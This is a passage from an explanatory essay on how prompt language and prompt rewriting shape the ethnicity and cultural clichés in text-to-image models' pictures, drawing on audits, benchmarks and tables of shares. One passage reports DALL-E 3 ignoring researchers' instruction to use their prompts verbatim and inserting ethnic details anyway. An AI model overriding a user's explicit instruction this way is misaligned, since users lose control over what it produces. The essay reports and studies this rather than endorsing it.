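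If the distance reached zero, the image model couldn't respond to the language at all. In practice something remains. The embedding of a prompt in language $l$ is then

$$e_l = e_{\text{en}} + \delta_l$$

where $\delta_l$ is whatever the training failed to remove. It can include errors of meaning, but also a fairly constant trace of the language itself.

A small trace of the prompt's language may show up in the face because the prompt doesn't specify the person's ethnicity. The word "accountant" strongly suggests a desk and office clothes, so a small change in the embedding is unlikely to move the scene to a beach, but it can change the person's ethnicity. This is an inference, though the "doctor" and "Doktor" pictures from Friedrich and colleagues fit it well, because the trait that changed was one the English prompt had left open.

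Some newer methods are designed to weaken the link between the language of a caption and the people in the picture. *MuLan* adds a small language adapter, with fewer than 20 million parameters, to an existing system and leaves the original encoder and image model unchanged. *NeoBabel* (2025) breaks the link by using language models to translate the captions, so that the same picture serves every language. With 2 billion parameters, its model produced more consistent images across languages than models with 7 and 8 billion. *NeoBabel* concludes that training strategy and data alignment matter more than size.

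A system that drew only white accountants in every language would be perfectly consistent but not varied. Both methods would probably carry over whatever default the underlying pictures contain.

### Surface over Semantics

Holtermann and colleagues give the most direct evidence about encoders, in a study that compared the effect of a prompt's language with the effect of the culture it named. They call the language and script the "surface" and the named culture the "semantics". They used 1,539 prompts, such as "A photo of a German woman", in each of 14 languages: English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Amharic, Turkish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Finnish. Every model used the same seed throughout.

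The score compares each picture with two averages, and an example with two-number embeddings shows how it works. (Real embeddings are much longer.) Take the Korean request for a German person. Let the average picture of a German person, across all languages and models, be $(1, 0)$, and the average picture from a Korean prompt, across all cultures and models, be $(0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the model returns a picture with the embedding $(0.8, 0.6)$. All three have length 1, so the similarities are simple products:

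$$\cos(\text{German}) = 0.8, \qquad \cos(\text{Korean}) = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.96$$

The score is $0.8 - 0.96 = -0.16$, so the picture follows the language of the prompt more than the culture it names. A picture at $(0.96, 0.28)$ would score $+0.16$. The averages for whole models are much closer to zero:

| Model | Text encoder | Advertised languages among the 14 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
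| AltDiffusion | XLM-R, multilingual | English and several others | 0.05 |
| Kandinsky 3 | Flan-UL2 | English, Russian | −0.007 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | XLM-RoBERTa, multilingual, with CLIP | English, Russian | −0.043 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP | English | −0.048 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | English | below 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | CLIP and T5 | English | below 0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | English | below 0 |

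Kandinsky 2.1 has a multilingual encoder from the same family as AltDiffusion's, yet its average is almost as low as Stable Diffusion XL's. A multilingual encoder evidently isn't enough on its own. One likely reason for the difference is that AltDiffusion's developers also trained the image model itself on captions in many languages, but the two models differ in other ways too.

Kandinsky 3's near-zero average may understate how much the prompt's language changes its pictures. For six languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Arabic, the descriptions of its pictures often contained words such as "butterflies" and "dreamlike". The average picture for each language pools all seven models, so a language effect found only in Kandinsky 3 barely changes it and may not show up in the score.

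The basic measurement holds up reasonably well. When the score indicated that a picture followed the language, a majority of three annotators agreed 95 percent of the time. Two other ways of converting pictures into embeddings, one of them trained without any text, gave similar patterns. The effect isn't specific to faces. When Holtermann and colleagues repeated part of the study with houses instead of people, the scores correlated at 0.88 with those for people.

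The pattern of scores doesn't simply follow the writing system either. Chinese and Korean use different scripts, but their scores had a correlation of 0.7. The correlation was only 0.3 for Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters.

### Inside the encoder

An encoder has a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the numbers for every token using the tokens around it. To see where the language effect arises, Holtermann and colleagues had the image model generate images from the unfinished output of every fourth layer. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3 in the 13 languages other than English, with four seeds per prompt.

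The scores were only slightly negative in the early layers, except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and became more negative in later layers. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that an encoder with too little exposure to a language relies on surface cues, and that the later layers amplify this tendency.

Some of the strengthening may occur just because the pictures become recognizable in later layers. Pictures from the early layers are often close to noise, with no recognizable person, so they can't resemble one culture much more than another.

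Image quality alone is a poor explanation for a second result from Kandinsky 3. From layer 20 onward, the scores for European languages moved back toward zero, while those for most Asian languages became more negative, even though the pictures came from the same layers of the same encoder. The encoder seems to extract the meaning of the European prompts in these layers, but not the meaning of most of the Asian ones.

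### What the stereotype figures measure

Holtermann and colleagues compared the words that were unusually common in the picture descriptions for each language with an existing list of visual stereotypes about each nationality. FLUX.1-dev's pictures from Chinese prompts matched 61.9 percent of the listed Chinese stereotypes, while its pictures from Finnish prompts matched none of the Finnish ones.

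The Finnish list has only one entry, "sauna", so zero coverage means only that this word was missing. The pictures Stable Diffusion made from Finnish prompts were still not neutral, as more than 68 percent of them showed trees, often in snowy forests.

The Chinese list has 21 printed entries, and 61.9 percent corresponds to 13 of them. Some are recognizable clichés, such as "tea", "rice" and "red". Others are "blonde", "brunette", "bright", "clear" and "left", and a picture that matches those is little evidence of stereotypes of Chinese people. A human annotator found that 96.4 percent of the detected words described the pictures, so the detection is mostly accurate and the weakness is in the list.

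Together, the FLUX result and the one from *IMAGINE-E* show that the same model family handles Chinese prompts poorly but still produces pictures full of things associated with China. This is what one would expect if the encoder detects that the text is Chinese but captures little of its meaning. However, none of these results is a count of Asian faces.

The trace isn't always cultural. The word "blood" appeared in the descriptions of almost a quarter of the pictures that Kandinsky 2.1 made from Chinese prompts for an ordinary person.

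Results from LingT2I, a newer and broader benchmark, suggest that the language of a prompt affects much more than portraits. *On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) introduced the benchmark, which has 33,000 prompts in ten widely used languages. It tests whether the picture has the right content and whether the system can render written text in it. Quality differed between languages, the trade-offs depended on the language, and the pictures had recurring patterns that reflected the language's cultural context. LingT2I wasn't designed to count ethnic groups, but researchers can use it to check how well a model handles a language.

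### Why Chinese prompts don't reliably bring more Asian faces

In the audit by Wei and colleagues, Chinese prompts didn't produce clearly more Asian faces, even though all four models were Chinese. They should have if Chinese captions tend to accompany pictures of Chinese people and the embedding contains information about the prompt's language.

This can fit the explanation if we separate a model's default from the effect of the language, $\delta_l$. A good bilingual encoder makes $\delta_l$ small, so a Chinese prompt produces nearly the same mix of people as an English one. If the English default is mostly white, the Chinese result will be too. Only models that handle Chinese badly should show a large shift.

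Evidence from current systems is consistent with that. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave six systems 960 descriptions of social situations, such as a teacher and students talking in a classroom, and judged which cultural values the pictures conveyed. Switching from English to Chinese did not change the direction of any value in any system. Naming a country, as in "Set the scene in China", had a larger effect, mostly on the strength of the values. But the study did not measure faces, and at least three of the six systems expanded the prompt first, so the encoder may not be why the directions stayed the same.

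When Wei and colleagues switched to Chinese prompts for Kolors, women almost disappeared from its pictures, but the people remained mostly white. The model's encoder clearly processes the two prompts differently, so a small language effect can't fully explain why Kolors defaults to white people.

If a Chinese model produces similar faces for Chinese and English prompts, the obvious possible explanation is its training pictures. A Chinese developer can start from the same web collections as everyone else and add Chinese captions by machine translation, as NeoBabel's developers did for their languages. Chinese text would then accompany largely white faces, and the captions would no longer be a reason to expect Chinese prompts to change the faces. It is not known whether this happened, because nobody has publicly audited these models' training data in comparable depth. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026)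 compared 18 models and ranked Qwen Image 2.0 Pro fourth for image quality with English prompts and sixth with Chinese ones. The paper suggests that the model benefits from English-language training data, but a two-place difference is weak evidence because rankings also depend on how the other models did.

Selecting attractive pictures could add to the white majority in the same way as the filters described above. This explanation would also fit Hunyuan, whose developers may have used different pictures or selected them differently. About 90 percent of the people in Hunyuan's images are Asian even when the prompt is in English, so the prompt language isn't the cause.

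The models may also have learned what Chinese settings and people look like but fail to use that knowledge when the prompt is neutral. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Culture Fades* that multilingual prompts often lead to culturally neutral or English-biased pictures. In the two models they examined, they traced this to weak activation of the relevant parts of the network. Amplifying those parts made the pictures more consistent with the culture of the language without retraining, which means the knowledge was already in the models.

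Shi and colleagues report too little influence of the language, and Holtermann and colleagues too much. Both can be right if the result depends on how well a model has learned the language. If the language is unfamiliar, the trace would dominate and the pictures would contain many clichés, whereas if it is familiar, the translation would work and the model would return to its usual default.

German in Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't fit this account easily. When Holtermann and colleagues plotted that model's pictures, those from German prompts mixed freely with those from English, French, Italian and Spanish prompts, while those from Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts formed a separate cluster. This suggests that German is a familiar language to the model, yet Klassert and colleagues found their largest shift in its medium version. The prompts may explain the difference. Holtermann and colleagues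 always named a culture, which largely settles who appears, but a German request for an accountant leaves that open, so even a weak trace of the language may decide it. A two-dimensional plot would also miss any difference that isn't among the largest.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image the same unspecified prompts in English and Chinese, with any prompt revision switched off, and comparing the share of Asian faces. If the cause is familiarity with the language, the share should rise sharply with Chinese prompts in FLUX.1-dev and only a little in Qwen-Image. A large rise in both would suggest that the captions are the cause instead.

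## What happens when the system rewrites the request first

Prompt revision changes the text before it reaches the encoder. A German prompt may therefore reach the image model in English, and "a man" may become "a Burmese man". Either change can alter the faces in the image, regardless of how the encoder would have handled the original prompt.

### What the rewriting adds

Urman and colleagues published several requests along with the texts that replaced them. In one case, DALL-E 3 turned an Arabic prompt for a person doing sports in Egypt into an English description of someone "of Egyptian descent" running beside the Nile in light fitness clothes, with the pyramids in the background. The user had named the country, but the language model translated the request and added the person's ancestry, the specific sport, the clothes and the landmarks before the image model generated the picture.

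The rewriting can also assign ethnicities when the prompt gives no hint of a place. For the English prompt "a family", DALL-E 3's rewritten version specified an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children, who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. Imagen 4's version of "a couple" described a man with short dark hair and a woman with long brown hair on a beach at sunset, but gave neither an ethnicity. The couple's ethnicities therefore depended mostly on the image model rather than the language model that rewrote the prompt, although the hair colours narrow the possibilities a little.

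### When the prompt language disappears, and when it becomes a word

In *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation* (2023), Jun asked DALL-E 3 for separate images of a man, a woman and a person in English, Korean, Mandarin, Burmese, Armenian and Zulu. Jun generated 20 images for each prompt in each language, 360 in total, and read the prompts as DALL-E 3 had rewritten them. The rewritten prompts were all in English, and 66 percent of them mentioned ethnicity, though none of the original prompts did.

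The language of the original prompt still affected the result. Burmese prompts often became English descriptions of a Burmese person. Zulu prompts produced a description of an African person more than half the time, compared with about 20 percent for English prompts. With 60 images per language, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But none of the rewritten Korean prompts mentioned Korean people. Some may have used a broader word such as "Asian".

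Translating prompts into English therefore doesn't guarantee that the image model gets the same request from everyone. Jun suspects that the system passes information about the original language to the rewriting step, but a simpler explanation is that the language model recognizes that the prompt is in Burmese. In either case, the word "Burmese" is a much stronger cue than the traces of language that Holtermann and colleagues found in encoders, because it explicitly specifies what kind of person to show.

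Translating German prompts into English seems to remove most of the effect of the prompt's language. Marklová and Delucchi Danhier (2025) tried German and Hebrew prompts in a pilot for *Human asymmetries in AI art*, a study of whether image models place the person who acts on the left or the right of the picture. DALL-E 3 translated all the prompts into English first. This fits the finding by Klassert and colleagues that the ethnic shares in DALL-E 3's images hardly differed between English and German prompts.

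By contrast, FLUX.1-dev showed no visible rewriting. For Hebrew sentences, it drew Middle Eastern buildings or stereotypically Middle Eastern people at a market instead of what the sentences described. For a German sentence about a cat chasing a mouse, it often drew only a cat, or two cats. The pilot has no counts, so it can't show how often either happened. But it illustrates the trade-off, because without translation the Hebrew text cued a region but conveyed little of what the sentence said.

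In the same study, Marklová and Delucchi Danhier followed OpenAI's advice and told DALL-E 3 to use their English prompts exactly as written, but it often changed them anyway. For example, it changed a sentence about a doctor examining a patient to specify a South Asian female doctor and a Middle Eastern male patient. It added such details so often for certain prompts that the researchers kept the resulting images.

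Urman and colleagues found that, among newer systems, Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, as DALL-E 3 did, but GPT Image 1.5 left 52.6 percent of them in another language. That share ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the language, country and topic. With GPT Image 1.5, the language of the prompt can therefore affect both what the language model adds and how the encoder processes text that is still in Finnish or Arabic. The researchers chose a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, for the rewriting, and a larger one might translate more or less often.

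### When the rewritten prompt names no one

If the rewritten prompt doesn't specify ethnicity, the image model falls back on its own default. In tests in March and April 2024, Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times. The rewritten prompts described tailored suits and offices with skyline views but didn't mention ethnicity, gender or age, and all 20 pictures showed a young white man.

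Although the sample is small, twenty out of twenty puts the white share for this prompt above about 86 percent with 95 percent confidence. Since no rewritten prompt asked for a white person, that majority must come mostly from the image model. The language model may still have contributed indirectly by adding details such as a luxury watch and a corner office, which an image model can associate with white men.

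Baum and Villasenor also found that adding "a group of" to a prompt could change how the system rewrote it. "Rich people" became a description of a ballroom party with no mention of diversity, while "a group of rich people" became a description of "a diverse group". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures for "a group of rich people" showed some variety in skin tone, and even those notably lacked people with Asian ancestry. The word "diverse" doesn't specify which groups to include, so that is left to the image model. The rewritten prompt for "a family" was more specific and described the mother as East Asian.

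A simple formula separates the two contributions. Let $q$ be the share of rewritten prompts that name an ethnicity, $a$ the perceived-Asian share in the pictures made from those prompts, and $b$ the perceived-Asian share when the rewritten prompt leaves ethnicity open. Then

$$P(\text{Asian}) = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

Suppose Asian people appear in 2 percent of the image model's pictures when the prompt doesn't specify an ethnicity, and in 25 percent when it does. If the language model adds an ethnicity to two thirds of the prompts it rewrites, close to what Jun found, the overall Asian share is about 17 percent. If the developer changes the instructions so that it adds one to only a tenth of them, the share falls to about 4 percent, even though the image model is the same.

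The values for $a$ and $b$ are invented, but the example shows how a different $q$ in each audit could help explain the conflicting results for DALL-E 3. Only the rewritten prompts from those audits could confirm this explanation.

### Comparing rewritten prompts across 15 languages

Urman and colleagues carried out the largest study of the rewriting itself. They built a benchmark called WORLDVIEW from 280 everyday subjects in 14 areas, including housing, work, religion and policing. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote the prompts, to avoid building Western assumptions into them. Each subject appears once in English with no place named, as in "a living room", and then in 31 pairings of a language with a country or region, such as Italian with Italy or French with Cameroon, for a total of $280 + 280 \times 31 = 8{,}960$ prompts. Native speakers checked the translations.

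The team submitted all the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, to Imagen 4 in March 2026 and to GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. They translated the remaining foreign-language texts into English before comparing them.

Their first measure, the Contextual Markedness Score, shows how far a rewritten prompt moves when the user names a country. It borrows the linguistic idea that the "unmarked" case is the one people don't bother to specify. For a subject $p$, a system $m$ and a context $c$ (the pairing of language and country), the score is

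$$\mathrm{CMS}(p,m,c) = 1 - \cos\big(e(p,m,\varnothing),\, e(p,m,c)\big)$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the rewritten text and $\varnothing$ means that the prompt was in English and named no place. If the two texts mean nearly the same thing, the score is close to 0.

When the user asks for "a living room" and names no country, the rewritten text is closest to the text for a living room in the United States. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. The United Kingdom was next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland with Finnish prompts had the highest average, up to 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts were nearly as high.

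A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. To find out whether the rewriting reduces a place to a few clichés, Urman and colleagues used a second measure, the Cultural Flattening Score. It looks only at words that the language model added, and picks out those that are common for one context but rare for the others. One component, prevalence, is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive in this way. The other, spread, is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words. The score is their average:

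$$\mathrm{CFS}(m,c) = \frac{\mathrm{Prev}(m,c) + \mathrm{Spread}(m,c)}{2}$$

Swiss and Nordic contexts scored highest, up to 0.55 for Finland with Swedish prompts in GPT Image 1.5. Only 15 to 22 percent of their added vocabulary was distinctive, but words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in 77 to 96 percent of the prompts, including ones about politics or advertising. The added words included "desert" and "thobe" (a long robe) for Saudi Arabia, and "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt.

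The ranking depends partly on the formula. The ordinary average does not penalize contexts that score high on one component and low on the other, although Urman and colleagues write that they chose it for that purpose. A prevalence of 0.20 and a spread of 0.90 average 0.55, the same as two values of 0.55, whereas a geometric mean would give 0.42 for the uneven pair. Switzerland and Finland may therefore lead the ranking mainly because a few words appear everywhere, which is a real finding but narrower than the score's name suggests.

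### What the added words reveal about ethnicity

Neither score is based on counting faces. The researchers also removed country names and words such as "Egyptian" before making their word lists. That was sensible for studying clichés, but it hides the added words that matter most for perceived ethnicity. If every rewritten Hindi prompt had asked for an Indian person, we couldn't tell from the lists.

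Names of other ethnic groups stayed in. For mainland China, the ten most distinctive words that DALL-E 3 added include "Han", "Uighur", "Hui", "Zhuang", "Manchu" and "Tibetan". For Cameroon, they include "Fulani" and "Bantu". DALL-E 3 evidently varied people's ethnic group within a country as well as between countries. A face classifier would probably miss much of this variation, since it would label most Han, Zhuang and Manchu faces as Asian.

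The corresponding lists for Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 have no ethnic groups for China, only words such as "dragon", "skyscraper" and "cheongsam" (a fitted dress). The newer systems may insert fewer ethnic labels, or they may use labels too broad to be distinctive. GPT Image's lists do contain "Asian" for Taiwan and "Arab" for Saudi Arabia, though both words could describe buildings as easily as people.

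A more basic limit of the design is that, outside the English-speaking contexts, the prompt's language and the named country change together, so the high score for Finnish prompts about Finland could come from either. Comparisons within one language avoid this problem. The prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Australia were all in English, so language can't explain why the United States scored lowest of the four.

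The benchmark also has Swiss prompts in German, French and Italian, which make it possible to compare languages while the country stays the same. The most distinctive words are nearly the same in all three languages, and India's lists also overlap heavily between English and Hindi. So the language seems to have little effect on the vocabulary once the user has named a country. But WORLDVIEW has no foreign-language prompts without a country, so it can't show how rewriting changes a German request for an accountant that doesn't mention one.

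### Original and rewritten prompts on the same image model

A cliché in both the rewritten text and the picture might have appeared without the rewriting. To test this, Urman and colleagues took two image models that have no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, and gave them both the original prompts and the versions that GPT Image 1.5 had rewritten. All other settings stayed the same. A third model then described the pictures, and the team compared how often particular words appeared. These are some of the results for FLUX.2-dev:

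| Country named in the prompt | Word in the description | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| Australia | desert | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| India | kurta | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |

Because the same image model drew both sets, the rewriting caused these differences. But some clichés also appeared without it. For India, both models drew some traditional clothing from the original prompts, and "bindi" and "dhoti" were distinctive only in the pictures from those prompts. In SDXL Lightning, the increase in markedness for India was also too small to rule out chance.

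The flattening scores for these pictures reach 1.29, but an average of two shares can't exceed 1. The appendix describes the scores as prevalence plus spread, so the researchers apparently didn't divide by two here. The increases between original and rewritten prompts are still meaningful, but the scores can't be compared with those for the rewritten texts.

The main test used only English prompts, for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. Urman and colleagues left out other languages because a prompt's language can change the picture by itself. They later added a smaller test for Switzerland, which compared three versions of each request: a German, French or Italian translation, an English prompt with "in Switzerland" added, and the rewritten form of that English prompt. Rewriting had an effect beyond that of language. It introduced words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue",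 while switching language alone mostly changed words with no cultural meaning, such as "billboard".

Even in the Swiss test, the language model only rewrote English text, so the test doesn't show what happens when it rewrites a German or Burmese prompt, which is the case that matters most for comparing languages. Because the team analyzed descriptions of whole scenes, the causal result is about flags, clothes and landscapes. It is reasonable to expect that inserting "East Asian woman" changes the face too, but this experiment didn't measure that.

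### Traditional dress

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) also examines clothes. Alsudais prompted DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro (Nano Banana Pro) for images of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer or working on a laptop. In 28.4 percent of the 2,060 images, people wore clothes that looked traditional. The share was 70.4 percent for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0 percent for South Asia. Some people were jogging or playing soccer in clothes that were impractical for either activity.

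DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts partly explain why some images show traditional dress. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3 percent of the rewritten prompts that produced such images and in 16.6 percent of the rest. In one case, DALL-E 3 changed a request for a Saudi couple cooking at home into a prompt for a Middle Eastern couple in traditional Saudi attire.

The gap between 50.3 and 16.6 percent probably overstates the effect of the word "traditional". The word appeared in 88.5 percent of the rewritten prompts for cooking and 1 percent of those for laptop work, and cooking scenes also had the most traditional clothes. In the cooking prompts, "traditional" may refer to the food, as it does in the Saudi example. A fairer test would compare images with and without the word within each activity.

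Gemini 3 Pro's results also weaken the case for rewriting as the main cause. The model put people in traditional clothes in 25.7 percent of its images, not far below DALL-E 3's 31.1 percent, and Google's interface returned no rewritten prompts for it. Alsudais could not tell from the images whether Gemini had rewritten the requests without showing the result or whether its image model produces the same clichés without rewriting.

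All these prompts named a country, so the study shows how the images depict people from a given place, but not how often those people appear when the prompt doesn't name a place.

### When the user's location becomes part of the request

AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* compared Adobe's Firefly with Midjourney and the Russian model Kandinsky, using the same English prompts. Firefly appeared to rewrite prompts to vary skin tone and gender. It was also the only one of the three that seemed to take the user's country into account when the prompt didn't mention it. For a presidential candidate giving a speech, it adapted the flags and backgrounds to Spain for one user and to Germany for another.

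Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* describes a similar approach, in which developers can add country or cultural details to prompts and assign each region a distribution of race or skin tone. A prompt such as "woman" should then return people representative of the user's region. Slides from Adobe (2024) also list more variety "during prompt inference" and separate strategies for different regions.

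It is less clear how well this works. In the Adobe forum post *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen* (itsf999, 2025), a user in Europe complained that pictures of several people showed mostly people of color. According to the reply marked as correct, Firefly matches ethnicities to the user's location, or to that of their VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be elsewhere. The user replied that they either used no VPN or connected through their own country. The complaint shows that a user's experience can differ from the stated rule, but a single complaint without a count can't show that the feature failed.

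The effect of a user's location can easily be mistaken for the effect of the prompt's language. If one team tests German prompts in Berlin and another tests English prompts in Chicago, a system like Firefly could generate a different mix of people for each team even if the language had no effect. Running both sets of prompts from the same place would avoid this.

### What an auditor needs to record

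The most useful record is the rewritten prompt for every image, rather than one per request, because the language model can write a new version each time. With the full set, an auditor can measure, for each prompt language, how often the rewritten prompt names an ethnicity, and then count the Asian faces separately for prompts that do and prompts that don't. These are $q$, $a$ and $b$ in the formula above.

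Companies differ in how much they reveal about prompt rewriting. OpenAI's guide for GPT Image 2.5 describes automatic revision, and how to read the revised prompt, for the conversational interface but not for direct calls to the image model. An auditor still shouldn't assume that direct calls leave the prompt unchanged, because DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts that researchers sent directly to it.

With Imagen 4, an auditor can run the same prompts with and without rewriting. When rewriting is on, Google Cloud returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words. Prompts with detailed instructions about lighting and pose, like those Mucher and colleagues used, can easily exceed that limit.

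Turning off the rewriting may not turn off translation. Google Cloud lists the prompt language as a separate setting and says that Imagen models natively support only English, so the system translates prompts from languages such as German, Hindi and Korean. An auditor who disables only the rewriting could believe they are testing German prompts when the image model is receiving English ones.

Other companies reveal less about how their systems rewrite prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include a system from xAI, but around March 2026 its interface began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt. The system still rewrote prompts, so an empty field doesn't show that the image model received the user's original prompt.

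Several other details can change the counts:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, its language and the user's location | A system may respond to the location as well as the language. |
| The image model, the language model that rewrites, the interface and the date | The developer can change the rewriting while the image model stays the same. |
| The language of the rewritten prompt | GPT Image 1.5 translates some prompts and not others. |
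| Every refusal | A refused request produces no face to count and no rewritten prompt. |

DALL-E 3 refused 72 percent of the political prompts about mainland China and 66 percent of those about Taiwan, but less than 17 percent of those about English-speaking countries. An audit that pooled the remaining pictures would have fewer political scenes from China than from Britain, so any difference between the people shown for the two countries could come partly from the missing scenes.

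To separate the two causes, researchers could extend the experiment by Urman and colleagues to unspecified prompts. They would write the same requests in English and German, have a commercial system rewrite both sets, and give all four sets to one image model that doesn't rewrite. They would then calculate the total variation distance (TVD) between the English and German shares, once for the original requests and once for the rewritten ones. If the TVD fell from 0.29 to 0.05, for example, the rewriting would have removed most of the language effect. If the TVD rose, the rewriting would have added to the effect, probably by turning the prompt language into words about the person. Burmese and Zulu would be better than German for detecting a rise, since Jun found the clearest signs of it there.

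## Attempts to correct the counts

Users can change their own prompts, providers can add instructions that users don't see, and developers can retrain the image model. Each method can raise the share of people of color, but the results are hard to control. Nearly all published tests used only English prompts.

### Naming an ethnicity

The simplest correction is to ask for "an Asian accountant" instead of "an accountant". This usually works for a portrait of one person. In the test by Wei and colleagues, volunteers recognized nearly all the Asian and Black faces generated from such prompts.

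Naming a group in the prompt works less well when the rest of the prompt strongly suggests another group. In *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024) asked three systems for a "monk who is Black". All 50 of Stable Diffusion's monks looked Asian. Of DALL-E 3's 53 monks, 35 looked Asian and only three looked Black. Adobe Firefly did better, with 26 Black monks out of 52. Changing the word order changed the mix of groups in all three systems. The DALL-E 3 result is the least certain because the team requested pictures in grids of nine, so the 53 monks came from only about six requests.

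Prompts that name two ethnicities can fail too. The Verge's *Meta’s AI image generator* (2024) describes dozens of attempts to get a picture of an Asian person with a white friend or spouse from Meta's tool on Instagram. Only one succeeded, showing an Asian woman with a white husband. The others typically showed two Asian people. The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024) reports that a day later the tool returned an error even for "Asian man in suit". Within an hour it could draw Asian people again, but it still made both people in a mixed couple Asian. Meta never explained either problem. This was a reporter's trial of a 2024 product, not a systematic count, but it shows that a system can draw too many Asian people when the user asks for only one.

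A newer and much larger test, *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar failure. It gave eight image models 47,040 prompts, some of which specified the ethnicity of each person in a pair. The models drew a white husband with an East Asian wife, but failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife. If the word "Asian" simply made both faces look Asian, the two requests should fail equally often, so the models have probably also learned which couples are typical. The models tested are older ones, ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Playground v2.5, so the result may not hold for current systems.

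Naming an ethnicity can also change traits that the user left open. When Luo and colleagues asked SDXL Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, for images of a tennis player, 51 percent of the players were women. The share fell to 35 percent when they added "East Asian" to the prompt and to 22 percent when they added "South Asian". A user who corrects the ethnic mix this way may therefore get mostly men.

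None of these tests used other languages. The closest evidence is Holtermann and colleagues' finding that most models' pictures followed the prompt's language more than the culture it named. Asking for "einen asiatischen Buchhalter" may therefore be less reliable than asking for "an Asian accountant", at least in models that handle German badly.

### Asking for diversity

Users who want a varied set of people may prefer to ask for variety and let the system choose the groups. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*. They asked for a CEO, a nurse, a software engineer, a teacher and an athlete, first with a plain prompt such as "A CEO in an office", then with added instructions to show a single person in a realistic style, avoid stereotypes and "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". Each model generated ten images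 per occupation with each kind of prompt, and human annotators labelled them.

The table shows the published shares averaged over the five occupations. Each cell gives the share for the plain prompt, then the share with the diversity instruction.

| Model | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 84% → 74% | 12% → 10% | 4% → 16% |
| Imagen 4 | 30% → 70% | 4% → 22% | 66% → 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 20% → 23% | 4% → 35% | 76% → 42% |
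| SDXL Turbo | 4% → 30% | 30% → 70% | 66% → 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 22% → 48% | 10% → 44% | 68% → 8% |

The instruction raised both the Asian and the Black share in Imagen 4, SDXL Turbo and Grok-2 Image. In FLUX.1-dev it raised mainly the Black share. In DALL-E 3, which already drew mostly Asian people, it slightly raised the white share instead. Raza and colleagues left the rarer labels, including Latino and Middle Eastern, out of the shares, so the table doesn't show how the instruction affected those groups.

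In several models the instruction overcorrected, leaving another group nearly absent. With the plain prompts, 70 percent of Grok-2 Image's nurses, 90 percent of its software engineers and 40 percent of its teachers were white. With the instruction, none were, and SDXL Turbo drew no white people in any of the five occupations.

Neither Imagen 4 nor SDXL Turbo came closer to an even mix of the three groups, although Raza and colleagues describe both as having diversified strongly. The total variation distance from equal thirds rose slightly from 0.33 in both models, to 0.36 in Imagen 4 and 0.37 in SDXL Turbo. It fell from 0.35 to 0.25 in Grok-2 Image and from 0.43 to 0.11 in FLUX.1-dev. Even FLUX.1-dev's mix was more balanced across all jobs combined than within individual jobs, as 83 percent of its nurses were still white and 80 percent of its athletes were Black.

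With ten images per cell, a share of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so the figures for single occupations are rough. But chance doesn't explain why white people disappeared from Grok-2 Image's pictures of nurses, engineers and teachers. Their count fell to zero out of about 30, which puts their true share below roughly 10 percent, compared with 67 percent before.

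The wording of the instruction may be part of the problem. It specifies diversity across a batch, but the published code requests one image at a time, and the model generates each image without access to the others. If it interprets "diversity" as "someone other than the usual white man" every time, the batch will contain no white men.

*DebiasPI* (2025) prompts DALL-E 3 repeatedly, choosing an attribute from a list for each image and tracking its choices against a target. Over 50 images, it exactly matched both even and uneven targets for race. However, choosing from the list of races produced only medium-brown skin, and DALL-E 3 didn't produce the four palest shades of the Monk scale even when the target was heavily skewed toward light skin. The exact match in race may therefore reflect the words in the prompts more than how varied the people looked.

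### Instructions the user doesn't see

A provider can add the request for diversity to users' prompts, so users don't have to write it but also can't see or remove it. The rewritten DALL-E 3 prompts that Jun collected are one example. The best-known case is Google's Gemini in February 2024.

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had added image generation to the Gemini app three weeks earlier, using its Imagen 2 model. Because the app had users all over the world, Google tuned it to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* adds that Gemini rewrote users' prompts to make the images more diverse.

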